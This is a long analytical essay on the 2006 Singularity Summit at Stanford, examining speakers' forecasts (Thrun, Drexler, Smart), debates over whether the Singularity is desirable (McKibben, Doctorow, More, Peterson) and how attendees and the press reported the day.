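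A race with a finishing line also makes progress look more sudden than it is. Thrun's team kept a better measure, the average distance between failures serious enough for a person to take over. This was about 1 mile in December 2004 and 20 miles in July 2005, and the last 418 miles before the qualifying event were free of failures. Suppose that failures strike at random, once every *m* miles on average. The chance of completing the course is then

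e^(−132/*m*).

The chance is about 1 in 700 when *m* is 20 and 73 per cent when *m* is 418. A team could therefore improve its car twentyfold and still look hopeless, but win after a second twentyfold improvement.

Those test figures rose faster than a steady exponential. The first twentyfold gain took seven months and the second about two. But the figures come from one team removing faults from one car on one kind of road. The faults that cause a breakdown every mile are usually the easiest to find, and city traffic would have introduced a new set of faults.

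### Thrun's two forecasts

CNN Money reported that Thrun expected robots to drive reliably in cities by 2010 and cars to drive themselves for most miles by 2030. He sounded just as sure four months after the Summit, when Forbes' *Data Driver* (2006) quoted him as saying, "Down the road, I know cars will drive themselves." His reason was that traffic accidents killed 42,000 people a year in the United States, and robots don't get drunk or fall asleep.

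The same figure shows how far Stanley had to go. Americans drove about three trillion miles a year, so they had one death for roughly every 70 million miles, while Stanley drove 418 miles between failures that made a person grab the wheel. The two rates are not directly comparable, because such a failure is much less serious than a death, but the gap is still large.

DARPA's next race, in November 2007, required the cars to obey California's driving laws. *Short Attention Span Theater* recorded Thrun's joke that Palo Alto residents should watch out. CNN Money's columnist, perhaps taking the joke literally, told readers that the race would use Stanford's campus streets. The race took place on a former air force base in Victorville, where six cars finished and Stanford came second.

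The 2010 forecast was at least ten years too early. In October 2010 Google, where Thrun had started a self-driving project, announced that its cars had covered 140,000 miles with people behind the wheel, ready to take over. Waymo, which grew out of the project, opened a driverless service to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. R&D World notes that autonomous cars now drive on the streets of cities including Austin, San Francisco and Shanghai.

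The 2030 forecast will almost certainly fail too. Waymo said in February 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week and hoped to reach a million by the end of the year. If it does, and the average ride is ten miles, which is a generous assumption, its cars will cover about one in every 6,000 miles that Americans drive. That share would then have to double about every four months until the end of 2030 to reach one half. Existing cars will also slow the change, since the average American car is more than 12 years old and most of the cars that will be on the road in 2030 are already there. Driver-assistance systems cover many more miles than robotaxis, but they still need a driver to watch the road.

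Like Thrun, Congress had been optimistic. Its defence law for 2001 set a goal that a third of the army's operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015, but the army fell far short of that goal.

### Drexler's machines that build machines

To build with atomic precision, Drexler's productive nanosystems would have to control where each molecule goes. Open Philanthropy's (2015) notes of a conversation with him describe arrays of nanoscale devices that guide the motion of reactive molecules. Chemists normally mix molecules and let them collide at random, but Drexler wanted machines to carry each reactive fragment to a chosen place so that it would bond only there.

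The Foresight Institute described the goal as a desktop factory. Tiny machines would work in a vacuum inside it, adding a few atoms at a time to a workpiece, and the factory could make a laptop with a billion processors. Drexler and John Burch had produced an animated film of the factory in 2005, which made the idea easier to picture but was not evidence that anyone could build it.

Such a factory needs parts as precise as the ones it makes, so nobody can build the first one directly. Drexler proposed working up to it in stages, with each set of tools helping to make the next. Living cells already contain ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and link amino acids into proteins. Engineers could design new proteins for ribosomes to make and use those proteins to build simple devices for placing molecules. They could then use these devices to make stiffer, more accurate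 ones from harder materials.

Ordinary exponential growth, d*x*/d*t* = *rx*, has a constant rate *r* and therefore a constant doubling time. Growth is super-exponential when the rate rises too, for example because better tools take less time to make their successors. Suppose the rate is proportional to *x*, with *x* starting at 1 and

d*x*/d*t* = *x*²/10, which gives *x* = 10/(10 − *t*).

If *t* is in years, *x* reaches 2 after 5 years, 4 after 7.5 and 8 after 8.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the formula gives infinity at year 10. Real factories would overheat or run short of energy or raw materials long before that. The "threshold" in Drexler's title was presumably the point at which tools become good enough to start this kind of growth.

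Design is the slow step in the loop. A factory that copies itself produces more factories, but somebody has to design and test each improved model. If people do this at their usual speed, the number of factories can grow very quickly while their quality improves slowly. Drexler was working on design as well as chemistry. A month before the Summit, Kurzweil Library's *Drexler on Physics and Computation* (2006) announced two of his papers, one on the physics of molecular fabrication and one on how to design and simulate nanosystems by computer. But an engineer who uses such software still sets the pace, so the fastest version of Drexler's loop seems to need machines that can do the engineering themselves.

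### The dispute over feasibility

Some critics thought the machines were physically impossible. *Nanotechnology (2006)*, a blog post from that September, describes an old objection that quantum uncertainty makes atoms behave more like erratic gnats than billiard balls, so nobody could make reliable devices out of them. Drexler answered that nature already had such devices, and pointed to the ribosome, which shows that a molecular machine can build things reliably.

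Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs, raised a harder objection. He argued that a machine could control a chemical reaction only by controlling all the atoms around it. That would take many tiny fingers, which would be too fat to fit because they would also be made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off. People at Stanford had heard of the quarrel. *Christine Peterson Talks Nanotech (2005)*, an account of a talk to the business school's futurist club, mentions it.

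Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His devices would hold a reactive molecule and press it against the right spot, and ordinary chemical forces would complete the bond, much as they do in an enzyme. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley objected that enzymes and ribosomes need water, and that their chemistry cannot make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler answered that his machines would use neither enzymes nor water.

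Smalley's argument about fingers was a caricature, but his point about water was good. Drexler's machines would work without water, so the ribosome is not an example of them. The ribosome is also too inaccurate. At best, it makes about one mistake in every 10,000 amino acids, which gives a protein of 300 amino acids a 97 per cent chance of being perfect. At the same error rate, the chance of completing a million steps without a mistake is e^(−100), which is effectively zero.

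Foresight Institute's *molecular tool for carbon transfer in mechanosynthesis* reports a later talk in which Drexler presented a computer-designed tool for placing carbon and stressed that each transfer must be highly reliable. A factory could also make small parts, test them and throw away the bad ones. These are sensible answers to the problem of accuracy, but they are theoretical. Calculations can show that the laws of physics allow a machine without showing that anyone can get there from today's tools.

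Twenty years later, the first stage of Drexler's route has gone very well. The biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. The later stages have barely started. In 2013 the chemist David Leigh and his colleagues reported an artificial molecular machine that joined amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does. It joined three amino acids and took about twelve hours for each, whereas a bacterial ribosome can add 15 or more per second. Nobody has built a machine that assembles another like itself, atom by atom, out of hard materials.

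In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Robin Hanson guessed that the field had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, with no noticeable acceleration, and that one to three centuries of work remained. His percentages imply somewhat less, 63 to 243 years, but they are rough guesses. His remark about acceleration is more useful, because a loop in which tools make better tools ought to speed up. Drexler could reply that the loop closes only at the threshold and that progress before then may be slow. That is consistent, but it means that nobody can use the pace of progress to judge how far away the threshold is.

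Drexler was more hopeful than Hanson. According to Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* (2014), he compared the field with digital electronics in the 1950s. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, so his comparison suggests that something equally important should arrive by about 2035.

### Smart's theory of everything speeding up

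Smart was looking for a general cause of acceleration. That spring, The Futurist (2006) had invited him to comment on Kurzweil's ideas. The two men agreed that change was accelerating and that a singularity was coming, but disagreed more about why, and about what would happen to intelligence afterwards.

According to organism.earth's *John Smart*, Smart's central idea is that complex systems become denser, more efficient and richer in information as they evolve. *Accelerating Change 2004* (2004), from Smart's own Acceleration Studies Foundation, applied this to computers. Each new kind of computing system would be more efficient than the last, depend less on people to reproduce its complexity, and work more like a living thing.

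Smart explained the trend by distinguishing evolution from development. Evolution tries many things, and nobody can predict the results in detail. Development follows a course, as when an embryo grows. Two acorns from the same tree grow different patterns of branches, but both become oaks. Smart thought the universe did both, so the arrival of faster and denser intelligence was predictable even though the details of history were not. In a paper dated 2008, which the Acceleration Studies Foundation lists among his work, he called the last stage a "developmental singularity". Intelligence would keep moving into smaller and denser forms until it approached the density of a black hole.

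Kurzweil expected the opposite, that intelligence would spread outward and eventually fill the universe. He also got his dates by extending curves, whereas Smart's theory gives no date. Smart's foundation put the singularity 20 to 140 years away, or between 2024 and 2144 counted from 2004, depending on which expert one agreed with.

The clearest test of Smart's theory is energy efficiency. He would be wrong about computing if several generations of computers became more powerful only by using more energy per calculation. This has not happened. The number of calculations a computer could do with a given amount of energy doubled about every year and a half in the late twentieth century, and has doubled more slowly since about 2000. This fits the claim that computers become more efficient, but not the claim that they do so at an accelerating rate.

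Smart's foundation added "however defined" to its claims about both efficiency and independence from people, which made them harder to disprove. If one measure of efficiency stops improving, a supporter can choose another, so an engineer can predict very little from the theory.

Astronomers could test Smart's idea that intelligence turns inward. Finding an old civilisation spreading from star to star would be strong evidence against it. They have found none so far, but this supports the idea only weakly, because they would also find none if no other civilisations existed.

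The comparison with an embryo is the weakest part of the theory. Biologists know that embryos develop predictably because they have watched many of them, and natural selection over many generations explains how the instructions for that development arose. But we have seen only one universe and one technological civilisation. Smart drew on the physicist Lee Smolin, who proposed that universes reproduce through black holes, which would give ours ancestors and a kind of heredity. Smolin did at least make a testable prediction, in 1992, that no neutron star would have more than 1.6 times the mass of the Sun. He later raised the limit to 2, and in 2019 astronomers reported a neutron star of about 2.1 solar masses.

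## Whether the Singularity should be wanted: McKibben, Doctorow, More and Peterson

A person can doubt that the Singularity will happen or that it would be good. In the press release that Yudkowsky posted, Todd Davies of Stanford mentioned both doubts in one sentence, but they need different arguments. Building the machines would settle the first doubt, while the second matters only if the machines are possible.

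Hofstadter doubted both the forecasts of a Singularity and whether it should be wanted. Bill McKibben, Cory Doctorow, Max More and Christine Peterson were more concerned with whether it should be wanted. The audience member who wrote for Science and Reason thought this the easier question and left it to "mere philosophers and op ed writers". He may be right that forecasting is harder, but the question of value cannot wait until the forecasts are settled, because by the time everyone agrees that a technology works, it is usually too late to decide against it.

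### McKibben on having enough

McKibben was an environmentalist. His first book, *The End of Nature*, was about global warming and other damage to the natural world, and Science Musings' *When is enough enough?* (2007) suggested it might be the most effective call to environmental action since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. The title of his Stanford talk, "Being good enough", recalls his 2003 book *Enough*, which argued against genetically engineering children and against the wider project of remaking people. He saw this argument as part of his environmental work. Center for Genetics and Society's *Bill McKibben interviewed by Marcy Darnovsky* introduces climate change and human biotechnology as two aspects of the use of technology to transform nature.

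*Enough* opens with McKibben running a marathon. He was nowhere near the front, but the race mattered to him because he learned what he could do when he was exhausted. A runner whose parents had bought her genes for endurance might finish much faster, but she could never be sure how much of the achievement was her own. Kurzweil gave a similar example at the Summit. According to a report that Fight Aging! quoted, he said that by the late 2020s artificial blood cells called respirocytes would let people sprint for 15 minutes without getting winded.

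McKibben's argument works better against some enhancements than others. People have had cars for more than a century and still run marathons, because runners agree not to drive. A limit people choose can make an achievement meaningful just as well as one imposed by biology. An adult with respirocytes could presumably switch them off on race day, but an engineered child has no such choice. McKibben concentrated on such inherited changes and accepted gene therapy for people who were already ill, so Hibbard oversimplified his position by calling it a total prohibition.

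McKibben also argued that parents would be caught in an arms race. Suppose an enhancement costs a family 1 unit and gives a child an advantage worth 3 over children without it. If no one else buys it, a family that buys it gains 2. If everyone else buys it, a family ends up 1 worse off if it buys and 3 worse off if it doesn't. Each family does better by buying, whatever the others do, but when they all buy, every family is 1 unit worse off than if none had.

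This is why McKibben wanted a collective refusal rather than leaving the choice to individuals. But the argument applies only to advantages that come from being ahead of others. A child immune to malaria, for example, loses nothing when the neighbours' children become immune too.

McKibben argued that societies can refuse a technology. He pointed to the Amish, who decide together which machines to allow, and to Japan, which largely gave up guns for more than two centuries. Neither example is very encouraging, because a country with a modern army protects the Amish, and Japan's isolation ended after American warships arrived in 1853.

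### Are people less happy than fifty years ago?

At Stanford, McKibben supported his case with evidence about happiness. According to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's live blog of his talk, quoted by Fight Aging!, he claimed that humans as a whole were less happy than 50 years earlier, and that "technoprogressives" always answered that more is better.

Nobody could have known this about humans as a whole, because no worldwide survey goes back to 1956. The best long series available by then suggested the opposite. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart and his colleagues (2008) found that happiness rose in 45 of 52 countries between 1981 and 2007, although part of the rise may come from changes in how interviewers asked the question.

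McKibben's claim about Americans was better supported. *Economy based on community, not growth, may sustain humanity after peak oil* (Densmore, 2006) reported a talk McKibben gave in Massachusetts the month before the Summit, in which he suggested that an economy built around community might make Americans more satisfied with their lives for the first time in 50 years. The National Opinion Research Center in Chicago has long asked Americans whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. About 35 per cent chose "very happy" in 1957 and slightly under a third in 2006, although average income had more than doubled after inflation. It would therefore be fair to say that Americans had become no happier.

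It is a surprising result, because richer people and richer countries generally report more satisfaction. The economists Daniel Sacks, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2012) estimated that satisfaction rises by about 0.35 standard deviations for each unit of the natural logarithm of income. Doubling everyone's income should therefore add

0.35 × ln 2 ≈ 0.24 standard deviations.

If happiness follows a bell curve, a shift of that size would have raised the share of very happy Americans from 35 per cent to about 44 per cent. Either growth did much less for Americans than the comparison with other countries suggests, or something else made them unhappier at the same time.

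The Center's blogger accused McKibben of confusing correlation with cause. This is a good reply to the claim that growth itself made people unhappy, since inequality, divorce or a change in what people mean by "very happy" might explain the figures just as well. McKibben wanted to trade some growth for companionship and "communities that work", so he seems to have believed that claim. But the blogger's objection is a weak reply to the more modest claim that fifty years of getting richer were not enough to make Americans report being happier. That is true whatever caused the figures, and it should worry anyone who expects the next fifty years of growth to do better.

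The blogger also called "more is better" a straw man, saying that virtually all the futurists he knew cared as much about living now as about living forever. But this defends the futurists' characters, not the arguments McKibben was criticising. Dick Lepre, who was in the audience, argued in nearly the way McKibben described. He wrote on Daily Kos that nanotechnology would make food, shelter, clothing and medicine so cheap that cost would not matter, and he summed up the economic vision as "gigantically greater Productivity".

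Lepre's version of "more" is also the hardest to dismiss. If satisfaction follows the logarithm of income, an extra $1,000 a year raises the satisfaction of someone living on $1,000 about 35 times as much as that of someone living on $50,000. More than a billion people lived on less than $1.25 a day in 2005. We can learn very little from McKibben's American evidence about how cheap food and medicine would affect them.

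His figures also leave out the length of life. American life expectancy rose by about eight years between 1956 and 2006. If people were equally happy throughout that period, each gained about an eighth more happiness in total, which weakens his use of the figures to argue against longer lives.

### Living and living forever

McKibben objected to the people he called "immortalitists" and said we should aim to live rather than to live forever. The Center's blogger called this "a remarkably shallow platitude" and saw nothing wrong with doing both.

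McKibben gave a fuller version in a text reposted in Synthetic Zero's *@billmckibben vs the Cult of the Singularity* (2015). He admitted that environmentalists like him might overvalue the present. But when James Hughes, the sociologist whom Hibbard had wanted at the Summit, promised that re-engineered minds would think "more profound and intense thoughts", McKibben said it sounded like talk in the parking lot after a Phish concert. The geneticist Lee Silver had imagined immortals as far beyond us as we are beyond primitive worms. These immortals spend their lives asking where the universe came from, why there is something rather than nothing, and what conscious existence means. McKibben found these questions profoundly uninteresting beside "how are you feeling" and "do you think you could ever love me too".

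People don't have to choose between these two sets of questions, since cosmologists also fall in love. But there is a better argument behind another of McKibben's questions, whether he can give someone a hand. People can help one another only while somebody needs help. If machines meet every need, a good deal of what people now value in each other loses its purpose. Bostrom later wrote a book about this problem, *Deep Utopia* (2024).

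That worry is about abundance, though, and a very long life could still have plenty of needs in it. To object to the length itself, McKibben needs something like the philosopher Bernard Williams's 1973 argument that an endless life would become unbearable. Williams thought that someone whose character stayed the same would eventually run out of things that mattered to her, and someone whose character changed enough to keep her interested would in effect become another person. But he also thought that most people die too early, and his argument against living forever gives no reason to limit life to 80 years.

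Curing ageing would not make people immortal. An American in her mid-twenties has roughly one chance in a thousand of dying in a given year. If everyone's risk stayed at that level permanently, people would live about 1,000 years on average, and half would die before 700. Only something like Kurzweil's backups of the mind would extend life much beyond that.

Kurzweil spoke again after McKibben and could have answered him then. In a remark that would have suited such a reply, he said that creating communities holds people together, "and I would like more time to partake of that". Fight Aging! quoted the remark from the journalist Dan Farber's report, but the quotation does not show when during the day Kurzweil made it.

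This is the best short reply to McKibben, because it starts from his own idea of a good life and argues for more of it. It does assume that people would treat each other the same way if they lived for centuries. An afternoon with a friend is valuable partly because she could have spent it elsewhere and won't have many more. But this point shouldn't be overstated, since people of twenty have far more time ahead of them than people of eighty, and nobody thinks young people's friendships are worth less.

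Kurzweil also had a more general answer to people who think human beings are fine as they are. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he called this view a "misplaced fond remembrance", because humans have always changed through culture and technology, and at an increasing rate. He is right about the history, but a long record of accelerating change, which weapons also have, does not show that the next change will be an improvement.

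### Doctorow: who holds the key

Doctorow's announced question was whether technology would serve us or control us. Unlike McKibben, he liked new technology a great deal. *Short Attention Span Theater* records that he recommended "continuous partial attention", the habit of following several things at once without concentrating fully on any. McKibben's idea of aiming to live probably did not include this habit.

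In a 2005 piece on Kurzweil, which the Lifeboat Foundation carries on its website, he wrote that he still didn't know whether the Singularity was "a spiritual or a technological belief system". Its trappings looked spiritual to him, since the pure and the just would live to see the great moment.

Doctorow's example of technology that controls people was digital rights management (DRM), the locks that publishers put on films, music and books to stop copying. He had campaigned against it for years. In a speech published by EFF, a digital-rights group that employed him, he told Microsoft that DRM does not work and is bad for society, business, artists and Microsoft itself.

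His argument that it does not work comes from cryptography. Ordinarily, a sender encrypts a message so that the recipient can read it and an eavesdropper cannot. With a locked film, the paying customer is both the recipient and the person the sender wants to keep out. Her player must contain the key for her to watch the film, so the maker has to hide the key inside a machine she owns. Somebody eventually finds it, as a Norwegian teenager and his collaborators did with DVDs in 1999.

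The maker therefore also needs the machine to disobey its owner when she asks for something forbidden, and the law to stop her from tampering with it. An American law of 1998 provided the legal protection by banning most tools for breaking such locks. *Notes* (2006), an account of a talk Doctorow gave at Harvard three months before the Summit, lists his tests for whether a business is incompatible with the Internet. Two of them are whether it makes criminals of most Internet users and whether it suppresses science. The recording industry had already suppressed research in 2001, when it threatened the computer scientist Edward Felten with legal action over a paper on the weaknesses of its music protection, and his team withdrew the paper from a conference.

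Doctorow (2011) later condensed his view into a rule in *Creativity vs. Copyright*: if someone locks something that belongs to you and gives you no key, the lock is not for your benefit.

The rule becomes much more important if Kurzweil is right. A person can throw away a DVD player that won't do what she wants, but she can hardly throw away the microscopic machines in her brain or the computer that runs her uploaded mind. Something close to this has already happened to more than 350 blind people who received retinal implants from Second Sight. The company stopped supporting the implants around 2020, when it ran into financial trouble. The patients depended on a device that only its maker could repair, though no one had set out to control them.

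Doctorow was partly right about the business side. Apple removed the locks from the music it sold in 2009, but film and e-book sellers kept theirs, and most listeners now rent music from streaming services that also use locks. Customers minded the locks less than he expected, as long as they rarely got in the way.

A more serious difficulty with his rule is that some locks protect other people from the owner. Hibbard's shut-off device for uncertified chips is the kind of lock that Doctorow opposed, and it would have to resist the owner for the same technical reasons. If computers can become as dangerous as Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared, a world in which every owner has every key is not obviously safer. Doctorow could answer that such locks get broken, and that governments would use them for other purposes. He would probably be right about both, but then it would be dangerous either to have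 such locks or to go without them.

### More: does wisdom come with intelligence?

In the title of his talk, More asked whether superintelligence would come with "superwisdom". He had long treated intelligence and wisdom as separate. In their 2002 conversation, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, he said he became interested in transhumanism after seeing how limited people are in wisdom, in intellectual and emotional development, and in their senses and bodies. More had always been dissatisfied with the human limits that McKibben thought gave life its meaning.

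If wisdom and intelligence are separate limits, removing one need not remove the other. To test this, suppose a frail man of 90 can have an operation. He has a 60 per cent chance of surviving it and living two more years, and a 40 per cent chance of dying during it. Without it he will live about one year. The operation gives him 1.2 years on average instead of 1, so a doctor who wants to maximise his remaining time should operate.

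But his granddaughter is getting married in six months, and he cares most about being at the wedding. The operation cuts his chance of that from near certainty to 60 per cent. A more intelligent doctor could estimate the odds more accurately, but could not tell from them whether the wedding or the extra months should count for more.

Intelligence would also help because a very perceptive doctor would notice that the man kept mentioning the wedding, and might ask him about it. So some of what people call wisdom, such as understanding others and foreseeing consequences, is an ability, and superintelligence should bring more of it. Whether the doctor then acts for the patient's sake depends on the doctor's goals. A doctor paid for each operation could use the same perceptiveness to talk the man into surgery. Bostrom (2012) later generalized this as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that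 more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

Some philosophers disagree because they think anyone who fully understood why cruelty is wrong would be moved to avoid it. Con artists are some evidence against this view, since they often understand their victims' feelings very well and use that understanding to rob them.

An experiment by the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues (2013) suggests that even the abilities can serve the wrong ends. They showed 1,111 Americans invented results for a skin cream. Among patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse; among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 per cent of the users improved, against 84 per cent of the others, though the cream looks good at first. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice the users' lower rate of improvement.

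The researchers then presented the same numbers as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. Numerate participants did well when the right answer suited their politics and much less well when it did not, so left and right disagreed most among the people best at the arithmetic. Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results, but it gives some reason to think that cleverer partisans may just be better at defending their side. Hibbard similarly feared people who became radically more intelligent but kept their competitive instincts.

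More hoped that people could improve their emotions as well. The obvious objection is that unwise people would be choosing the improvements. A man's desire for revenge gives him no reason to have that desire removed, just as Yudkowsky's self-modifying AI would keep its goals. But people are less consistent than that. Many smokers want to stop wanting cigarettes, and many angry people wish they were calmer. If a drug or an implant let them act on those wishes, they might become wiser without anybody imposing it on them. The same technology would also let an ambitious man get rid of his conscience, and employers or armies might encourage him to.

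### Peterson: getting people and the biosphere through

Like McKibben, Christine Peterson wanted to protect human beings and the natural world, but she wanted to do so while going through the Singularity rather than by stopping short of it. In her abstract, she wrote that advanced nanotechnology and machine intelligence would bring "mind-boggling change" to the physical world and the world of the mind, but that people need not give up trying to steer it. She promised to identify some "ground conditions" for success and reasons to hope that success was "not implausible".

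Peterson's claim is modest and less cheerful than Kurzweil's. The abstract does not list the conditions, but her other work suggests that she saw molecular manufacturing as part of the means of protection as well as the danger. According to *Christine Peterson Talks Nanotech*, she told Stanford's business school in November 2005 that the technology would make it possible to repair the body molecule by molecule and clean up the environment.

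The danger to the biosphere came from machines that copy themselves. Drexler had given the standard illustration in 1986. If each machine takes 1,000 seconds to build a copy, their number doubles 36 times in ten hours, from one to about 69 billion. If they could feed on plants or soil, they might consume a great deal before anyone stopped them.

The Foresight Institute, which Peterson and Drexler had founded, therefore published guidelines under which no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Following this rule costs manufacturers almost nothing. Drexler's proposed desktop factory would work in a vacuum with purified chemicals, so it could no more operate in the wild than a car could run on tree sap. The guidelines would largely prevent accidents, but would not stop someone from deliberately building a replicator that could copy itself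 in the wild.

Peterson looked to openness for that. A biography on Singularity Weblog credits her with coining the term "open source software", for programs whose code anyone may read and change, and says she became interested in it because she wanted to spread the benefits of technology. At the next Summit, in 2007, she spoke about "open source physical security". She later promoted sensors that would detect dangerous materials, such as bombs or germs, and whose workings the public could inspect to check that the sensors were not also spying on them.

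Openness works much better for detectors than for weapons. Publishing how a sensor works lets thousands of people find its faults, though it also helps smugglers evade it. Publishing the design of a self-copying machine could give an attacker most of what he needs, which is why Kurzweil and Joy had objected to publishing the 1918 influenza genome. Peterson's approach therefore depends on somebody deciding which designs to keep secret, and on the public trusting whoever decides.

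Her aim also leaves open what would count as bringing humanity through. If every person alive in 2006 became a machine a billion times more intelligent, and the forests were unharmed, Kurzweil would say humanity had come through, while McKibben would say it had died out. Hibbard had complained before the Summit that McKibben wanted to keep the world exactly as it was. Hibbard thought people should say which values they wanted to preserve, then look for ways to enjoy new technology without losing them.

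## How attendees and the press reported the day

The known press coverage of the Summit is one newspaper preview, two reports on the technology site ZDNet and a magazine column. Bloggers wrote the other accounts. That weekend, Fight Aging! remarked that the mainstream media were apparently still typing up their notes.

### The press

The *San Francisco Chronicle* published the preview, and the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of human genetic engineering, reposted its opening. The *Chronicle* asked in the second sentence what would happen to "mere mortals" if superintelligent machines arose, and it quoted Yudkowsky on the danger before turning to Kurzweil. Coverage after the event focused on Kurzweil and included very little about Yudkowsky.

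Dan Farber wrote the two ZDNet reports, "The great Singularity debate" and "Singularity: Technology, spirituality and the close box". The passages that Fight Aging! quoted from them are all about Kurzweil, and mostly about health and long life. Farber also noted Kurzweil's remark that the "real goal of life is to expand human knowledge". Fight Aging! chose the coverage most relevant to life extension, according to its *Longevity Meme Newsletter, May 15 2006* (2006), so the quoted passages don't show how much Farber wrote about the other speakers. The title "The great Singularity debate" suggests that he reported some disagreement.

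One of Farber's passages also appears, almost word for word, in the column that *Business 2.0* published through CNN Money. In the passage, Kurzweil promises that ageing and illness will be reversed, pollution stopped, and hunger and poverty solved. The wording matches the publisher's description of his 2005 book. The column's other long quotation, about 20,000 years of progress, repeats sentences from an essay Kurzweil put online in 2001. The columnist introduced the quotations as Kurzweil's "latest vision of the future". He may have read both aloud at Stanford, or the reporters may have copied them from publicity material.

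The columnist treated the Singularity as a business opportunity. He predicted that driverless trucks would cut shipping costs and ruin roadside restaurants, and that many McDonald's franchises would have to go mobile. He invited readers to email their "Singularity-based business plans", but did not consider that a machine more intelligent than his readers might write better ones. He also wrote that the desert race ran from Los Angeles to Las Vegas, although the 2005 course began and ended in Primm, Nevada.

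### Bloggers with connections

Many of the people who wrote about the Summit knew its organizers or speakers. Kurzweil's publicist, presumably Renee Blodgett, blogged about the day. Her closing post, which Fight Aging! quoted, linked to an album of photographs, some by Farber. This suggests that Farber and the publicist were on friendly terms, but sharing photographs is an ordinary courtesy and hardly evidence of bias.

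The fullest live account came from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), which posted at least five instalments during the day. CRN consisted mainly of two volunteers, Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, who wanted the world to handle the arrival of molecular manufacturing safely. Slashdot's *Responsible Nanotechnology Interview* (2006) lists Kurzweil as a member of CRN's policy task force. Seven weeks before the event, KurzweilAI.net, one of the Summit's co-sponsors, republished WorldChanging's interview with the group, *Revolution in a Box* (2006). CRN's blogger wrote that he knew most of the leading futurists, and he defended them against McKibben while McKibben was still speaking.

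Boing Boing had advertised the Summit with a notice from Tyler Emerson that listed "BoingBoing's own Cory Doctorow" among the speakers. Fight Aging! had praised the Singularity Institute in April and corresponded with Emerson. Steve Jurvetson, whom the organisers had announced as a speaker, appears to have written *Short Attention Span Theater*.

None of this was improper, and most of it was no secret. A small movement gets most of its publicity from people who already care about it. The writers' already settled views about the Singularity are a bigger concern than dishonesty. CRN's connection did not lead it to flatter the audience, as its probable report on the applause shows.

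Two days before the Summit, subscribers to a transhumanist mailing list discussed a possible ban on electronics, and there was some worry about whether anyone could report from the hall. Finney (2006), in *no electronics at Singularity Summit???*, had little sympathy for people who wanted to use their laptops during the talks. He posted an article about law schools that blocked web access in class, and suggested that bored listeners think critically about what the speaker was saying, write down their questions, and ask the best one or two at the end.

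The article blamed "continuous partial attention", a term that Linda Stone, a former Microsoft executive, had coined for the habit Doctorow went on to recommend from the stage. Doctorow also photographed the audience from the stage, so if there was a ban, nobody enforced it strictly. Bloggers who post live, as CRN did, don't have to rely on memory. But a blogger who is typing an objection to one sentence may miss the next, in which the speaker may answer it.

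### The talks they left out

Four of the accounts discuss particular talks and survive whole.

| Account | Writer's connection with the event | Talks described |
|---|---|---|
| CNN Money | None known | Kurzweil, Thrun |
| *Short Attention Span Theater* | Probably Jurvetson, an announced speaker | Doctorow, Hofstadter, Thrun |
| Daily Kos | Audience member | Kurzweil, Thrun, Drexler, Smart |
| Science and Reason | Audience member | Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Thrun |

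Thrun's talk is the only one that appears in every row, though he said very little about the Singularity. It was popular because he was funny and had videos of a car driving itself through a desert. He also showed slides about the misfortunes of Stanford's rival, Berkeley. Dick Lepre, who wrote the Daily Kos account, enjoyed Thrun's story that his team loaded the race map in 30 seconds and spent the rest of the two hours before the start drinking beer. Lepre also liked the talk because Thrun "had actually done something".

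None of the four mentions Bostrom or Yudkowsky. *Short Attention Span Theater* comes closest to their subject, with a joke that regulators would insist on animal trials before anyone uploaded a human mind, so the first superintelligence might be a bonobo. The joke touches on a serious question, since it would matter a great deal whose values the first superintelligence had.

Farber and CRN may have covered the two men in passages that Fight Aging! had no reason to quote. Even so, it is striking that four writers with such different interests all left them out. Neither man was famous in 2006 or had a machine to demonstrate. Science and Reason also had a principled reason for the omission, since it left questions of good and bad to the philosophers.

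People who already followed the subject took the danger more seriously. Hibbard had started an argument about regulating AI on several mailing lists that week, but no reporter seems to have noticed. The emphasis had changed by the following year, when Bailey (2007) opened his report on the second Summit with the question in its title, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*

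### Three verdicts

Lepre, who wrote about macroeconomics, was "stunned by the reactionary attitude of many of the speakers and the audience" at the Summit. He complained on Daily Kos that many speakers expected Kurzweil's ideas to end in disaster. He detected "luddite technophobia" even in academia, but then wondered whether that was unfair. He suggested that the mood might have more to do with global warming and with the fears that had held back nuclear power in the 1970s.

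Lepre was right that several speakers were worried. Bostrom spent his whole talk on ways that humanity might be ruined. But "reactionary" is the wrong word for Bostrom, who had argued that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care. Lepre treated Bostrom's warning about how to build it as an objection to building it at all. The word fits McKibben much better, since he wanted people to refuse the technology.

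Lepre also conceded more to the worriers than he seems to have realised when he wrote that the rewards made the whole thing worth trying "as long as the risk of creating a disaster is minuscule". Bostrom had written that it would be misguided to put the risk of an existential disaster, from all causes, below 25 per cent. That number was largely a guess, but Lepre did not try to explain why the risk was small, as his own condition required.

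Science and Reason gave a different reason for disappointment. Its writer found little science in the ideas and wanted the more rigorous discussion that Hofstadter had called for. He had gone to Stanford intending to write about the Summit, but afterwards "couldn't think of much very useful to say". Still, he thought Kurzweil, who gave the keynote, might be the most rigorous of the speakers apart from Thrun, and interesting once one got past the extrapolated curves.

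He also noticed that Drexler looked very bored and did not come back after lunch, though Drexler may have had another appointment. Lepre named Drexler as one of three speakers, besides Kurzweil, who impressed him.

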